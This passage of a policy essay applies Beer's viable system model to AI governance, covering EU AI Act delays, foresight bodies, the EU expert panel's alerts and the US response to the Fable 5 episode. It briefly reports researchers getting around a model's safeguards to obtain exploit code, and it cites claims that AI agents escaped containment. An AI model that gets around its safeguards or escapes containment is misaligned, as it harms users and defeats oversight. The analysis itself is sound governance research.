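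The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. Neither reason involved an unexpected development in AI. In 2024 the lawmakers had set dates that the regime's own operations couldn't meet, so in Beer's terms the regime's model of itself was wrong. A proper exchange between Systems 3 and 4 might have produced later dates, or more money for standards and authorities, before companies began to prepare for August 2026. Schrepel (2025), in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, had already argued that stopping the clock wouldn't make the law adaptive. The delay didn't itself change how the Commission learns or who can ask for a revision.

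The same law added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, often called nudification apps, and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados's *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The preamble links the change to the yearly review under Article 112 and to developments since 2024, including the widespread use of such systems.

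So the regime can add a prohibition when it has to, but it added this one after the harm had spread. A lack of foresight hardly explains the delay, because an app called DeepNude had caused an outcry in 2019, well before the first draft of the Act. The gap in the AI Act looks smaller if the viable system is EU law as a whole, because a 2024 directive on violence against women already required member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes without consent.

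### Legislative lags and new models

Beer's warning about organisations that take longer to change than new technology takes to arrive applies naturally to the AI Act, which needed more than three years to get from draft to law. During that time OpenAI alone released ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* cites estimates that computing power and better algorithms together multiply the effective resources behind AI by 12 to 15 times a year. Even at the lower rate, three years give 12³ = 1,728 times as much. (The think tank calls this a gain in "effective capability", which is misleading, since a model with a thousand times the resources isn't a thousand times as capable.)

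Most new models don't require a new law, so these figures make the law look slower than it is. A ban on social scoring, for example, applies to next year's models as well as this year's. Beer's comparison depends on how often a development makes the existing rules inadequate. Between April 2021 and July 2026, lawmakers changed the text of the Act for at least two such developments, general-purpose models and nudification apps, or about one every two and a half years.

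| Change | Start | Rules apply | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, as first planned | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, after the Omnibus | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| Ban on nudification apps | November 2025 at the earliest | December 2026 | About 1 year |

The last row starts with the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, the date given in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amending law was in force by 27 July 2026, just over eight months later.

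By this rough measure, the high-risk rules fail Beer's test badly, while the ban passes if time is counted from the proposal. But the count includes only developments that lawmakers acted on. Schrepel says the Act's drafters didn't anticipate AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and interact with one another. If agents and a few other developments also call for new rules, the average interval falls to a year or less, and even the Omnibus looks slow.

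### Can broad wording do the work?

One reply is that a well-drafted law doesn't need frequent amendment, because courts and regulators can apply broad terms to new technology. This is sometimes right. Broad wording saves regulators from writing a separate rule for every product. The Act's definition of an AI system, for example, isn't tied to any one technique and easily covers chatbots.

However, a broad definition is less precise. Clarke argues that the definition would include a program that valued a bakery's output in 1951, even though the Act's preamble says it shouldn't cover rules written entirely by people. Broad wording also helps only while the categories behind it make sense. The problem with the 2021 draft was that it sorted AI by purpose, which a looser definition of AI would not have changed.

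### Powers the Commission already has

Another reply is that the Commission can change parts of the Act without new legislation. Article 7 lets it add high-risk uses within the fields that the Act already lists. Article 7(3) also lets it remove uses that no longer pose significant risks, provided overall protection doesn't fall, although Schrepel wrote that it can't remove any. The Commission can also adjust the computation threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, can recommend changes to the high-risk and prohibited lists. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) also cites codes of practice and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under supervision, and says the Act may be among the most adaptive of the EU's digital laws. Schrepel, too, rates the Act's institutions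 for learning above those in the other seven laws he studied.

The quick powers mean that the Act is not frozen, but they cover only what EU law calls non-essential elements. Banning a new practice or adding a new field of high-risk uses still takes the full legislative procedure. This division is defensible in Beer's terms, because questions about the regime's purpose belong to System 5. But the quick powers would not have helped with the problem of 2022, which concerned the structure of the law. Their existence also doesn't show that anyone is looking for reasons to use them.

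### Slow on purpose

Lawmakers may also foresee a change and decide not to act, because rules that changed with every new model would be hard for companies to plan around and easy to enforce arbitrarily. Schrepel accepts this and proposes making revisions predictable. For example, he would let member states with at least 35 per cent of the EU's population demand a review, and would make reviews compulsory when measures such as the number of harmful incidents cross a set threshold. This would give regulators more ways to notice problems, but a threshold based on incidents would trigger a review only after harm had occurred.

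Politics can slow regulation too. Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) attributes the Commission's recent deregulation to a fear of missing out on AI. If that is right, policy did respond to a forecast, but the forecast was about Europe falling behind economically rather than about harm from AI. System 4 may have been working, and System 5 may have preferred one of its forecasts to another. Critics can call that a bad choice without claiming that nobody looked ahead.

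A missed forecast doesn't prove that System 4 is absent either. *The science of the unknowable*, a history of Beer's work, finds that he assumed throughout that the world can always surprise us. To show that the AI Act's regime is a headless chicken, someone would have to find important developments that nobody in it was responsible for examining. To show dissociation, they would have to find a warning that officials wrote down but that the people who run or revise the rules never properly considered. Pérez Ríos and Schrepel have not traced a warning through the Commission in this way.

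## Whether existing AI foresight bodies change the rules

Governments have set up several bodies to study where AI is heading, so we can check whether they gave warnings and what happened as a result. By Beer's standard, four things matter about each body: what it watches, whether its staff model possible futures or only report the present, who must respond to its findings, and which rule or decision has changed because of them.

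### Britain's horizon scanners

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and communications. Each would see only its own sector, so the government promised central functions to support them. One was horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of developments that may later require action. The reasoning resembles Beer's point about the insurance group in which nobody considers Borneo.

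The closest result was the Central AI Risk Function, which the science department set up in autumn 2023. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Lord Vallance, then science minister, said it brought policymakers and AI experts together to continuously identify, assess and prepare for AI risks. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up the department. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute move to the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet doesn't mention the risk function. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that the upheaval would cause a loss of focus just as the department had recovered from the disruption of being created.

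Vallance chairs a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government. According to *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the taskforce's main purpose is to direct and implement the government's AI strategy, and it will also lead AI adoption across the public sector. Directing the strategy could include System 4's work, but implementing it is mostly System 3's work.

The AI Security Institute is the stronger candidate for a System 4. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and its staff test the most advanced models, often before release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the Institute among the testers who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the company's AI model. The Institute also tracks trends, and in December 2025 it reported that models could complete apprentice-level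 cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Others can extrapolate from this measurement of change so far, but it does not model several possible futures.

No regulator has to act on the Institute's findings. A minister told the House of Lords only that the findings would inform the existing regulators' work, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. They have mainly influenced companies, which can fix the weaknesses testers show them. The National Risk Register, the government's list of dangers to prepare for, includes AI as a chronic risk. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next edition would cover scenarios in which people lose control of AI, a Cabinet Office minister replied that the government kept all the risks under review, as Parallel Parliament records.

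### Qualified alerts in the EU

The EU has given its experts a more formal way to raise an alarm. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise its AI Office and national authorities, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the AI Act's conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model, request changes or designate the model as a systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Designation requires the company to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

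The power to flag a systemic risk matters because the Act presumes one only above 10²⁵ operations of training computation. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Three years later, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would take only 10²⁵ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³, which is well below the threshold. The experts can alert the Commission to such a model, and the Commission can then designate it anyway.

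An alert resembles Beer's algedonic signal, but it is slower and reaches a lower level. Chile's alarms went up without a vote, whereas the EU's experts must first approve an alert by at least a simple majority, or 31 votes if all 60 take part. The implementing regulation (EUR-Lex) requires the vote because of the possible consequences for the company. That is reasonable, but a vote takes time and a worried minority may be outvoted. The alert then goes to the AI Office, which already supervises these models, rather than to the Parliament and Council, which act as System 5. Article 90 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu) sets no deadline for a response and provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

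Even a successful alert would normally lead the Commission to enforce the existing rules against one company. Changing the rules would need a separate decision.

The panel was also set up late. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the experts' alerts from August 2025 until it gained full investigative powers a year later. The Commission was still accepting applications that September, and for ten of those twelve months there was no panel. According to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement was about to begin in August 2026. It would be unfair to expect the panel to have changed a rule by the end of the year, but the delay shows that the Commission's warning system depended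 on people it had not yet recruited.

### International reports

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and brings together experts from about thirty countries, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It reviews the evidence on AI's capabilities, its risks and the available safeguards, but doesn't recommend policies. The 2026 edition divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks such as mass job displacement, as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

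The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, said that AI might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. That range was honest but too wide for a regulator to plan much around. The writing was finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced much better results from its new model o3, so the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had to add a note before publication. The team has since issued shorter updates between editions.

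The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). The two votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, which is home to most of the leading AI developers. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), but none of them has to reply.

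In Beer's terms, these two groups do part of System 4's work at the global level, where nobody does the work of System 3. No one there can tell them what is feasible or change present operations in response to their work. They can still supply outside information to national governments that have someone whose job is to use it.

### The US order and the withdrawn models

American officials acted much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the executive order of 2 June to that announcement.

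The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing.

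The new benchmark covers cyber capabilities but not, for example, effects on employment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order relied on existing funds. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for 2027 to run the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the order also created.

The government already had testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. But the event that tested the system in June began outside CAISI.

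Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of this and on 12 June used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

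This came much closer to an algedonic signal than anything in the EU's procedure. News of one finding reached senior officials, who stopped a product three days after its release. But Beer also wanted System 4 to combine alarms with other information before System 5 acted on them, and it isn't clear that anyone did this. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in saying this, and officials may have had classified evidence. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the government reported no expert-led evaluation. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If they reached that view of the old safeguards only after the shutdown, the alarm had bypassed the people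 best able to judge it.

The episode changed what companies do. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August, but it was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one exemption. The United States therefore has the clearest case of a warning that changed a decision, but the public can't examine the rules officials now apply.

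### The OECD's design

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has tried to design the missing connection between foresight and rules. Its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, public and expert engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. Strategic intelligence includes forecasting and horizon scanning. Agile regulation includes regulatory sandboxes, which can show regulators which rules need to change. The framework treats the five elements as interdependent, much as Beer treated Systems 3 and 4. Science|Business reported that science ministers endorsed the framework at a meeting in Paris.

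There is little evidence yet that foresight bodies change AI rules. OECD's *Steering AI's Future* (2024) maps existing AI initiatives onto the five elements. This shows that governments and the OECD already have many of the elements, but not that a government with all five makes better rules or makes them sooner. One of these initiatives, the AI Incidents Monitor, collects news reports of harm and near misses. The OECD also uses it to look for weak signals of future threats, though it will tend to miss dangers that have not yet produced an incident. A convincing test would compare how long governments with and without foresight bodies took to respond to the same development.

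### Wrong forecasts and early action

AI forecasts are often wrong, so some people doubt that closer links would help. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recent forecasters have underestimated progress. Those commissioned by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in 2021 expected the best model to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it scored 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. A single unlikely event doesn't prove a probability wrong, but together these recent cases suggest that regulators may act too late if they wait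 for a confident forecast.

An inaccurate forecast can also lead to the right decision. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage if a danger appeared. It is worth taking if the probability of the danger is above 10 ÷ 100, or 10 per cent. Forecasters who put the probability at 20 per cent when it is really 40 per cent would still give the right advice, but they would give the wrong advice if they put it at 2 per cent when it is really 20 per cent. If officials could get the same protection for £1 million by preparing a measure in advance, that would be worth doing at any probability above 1 per cent. Using forecasts to compare precautions in this way is close to Beer's idea of foresight as a way to test policies rather than predict outcomes.

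Early action also has drawbacks. Anthropic said that the June controls forced the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the new filter blocks more harmless requests from programmers. If the company was right about the weaker models, the country gained little from this. According to a summary by the legal research site beSpacific, the UN panel described the danger of waiting for clear evidence, which may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. These problems don't justify ignoring forecasts, but they do favour measures that officials can reverse quickly. The June controls, whatever their faults, lasted less than three weeks.

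### Dependence on companies

Regulators also get much of their information from the companies they oversee. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that developers often give its testers versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that the testers can see what the models can do. This makes the tests more informative, but if a developer declines to take part, the testers may have no access to its model until release. Anthropic has since offered the government earlier access to its models, along with staff and computing power. The offer would increase the testers' capacity and also their reliance on one of the firms they test.

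The EU's experts have an indirect legal route to information. A third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, must authorise a request, and the AI Office can refuse to pass it on to the company. The Commission can now compel companies to answer, which puts it in a stronger position than governments that rely on goodwill. British testers depend on both foreign companies and a foreign government. The June directive barred foreign nationals wherever they were, and Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

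Foresight that depends on companies can still be useful. The finding that prompted the June controls came from one company's researchers examining another company's model. But this dependence lets companies decide much of what regulators see. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that voluntary reports have proven insufficient, citing several recent cases in which AI agents escaped containment. Arnold calls for mandatory incident reports and powers to investigate serious cases.

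### Absent or weakly coupled

| Body | What it watches | Does it model futures? | Who must respond? | What has changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Advanced models and their safeguards | Mostly measures trends | Nobody | Companies' safeguards |
| EU scientific panel | General-purpose models | Mainly assesses current models | The Commission decides whether to act | Too new to judge |
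| International AI Safety Report | Capabilities, risks and safeguards | Broad possibilities | Nobody | No binding rule |
| UN scientific panel | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Mostly outlines trends | Nobody | No binding rule |
| US testers | Cyber and other security capabilities | Mainly tests current models | Nobody under the June order | Companies' safeguards; the June withdrawal began with Amazon's finding |

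The comparison shows that AI governance does have foresight, as Beer would have expected, since he thought every organisation has a System 4 of some kind. Weak coupling describes the problem in Britain, the EU and the international bodies much better than absence does, because their experts produce findings that nobody has to answer by a given date. The United States had a different problem in June, when its officials responded within days but apparently without a proper assessment from their own testers.

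Most of these experts study AI models, and there is little sign that anyone regularly tests the rules themselves against several possible futures. Beer's managers would have done this part of System 4's work with their simulator. The calculation about the EU's computation threshold is a very small example of such a test.

A government can tie expert advice more closely to its decisions without giving experts the power to make rules. Under Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, an independent committee reports to Parliament every year on progress towards the country's climate targets. Ministers can reject the committee's advice, but the government must publish a response by 15 October.
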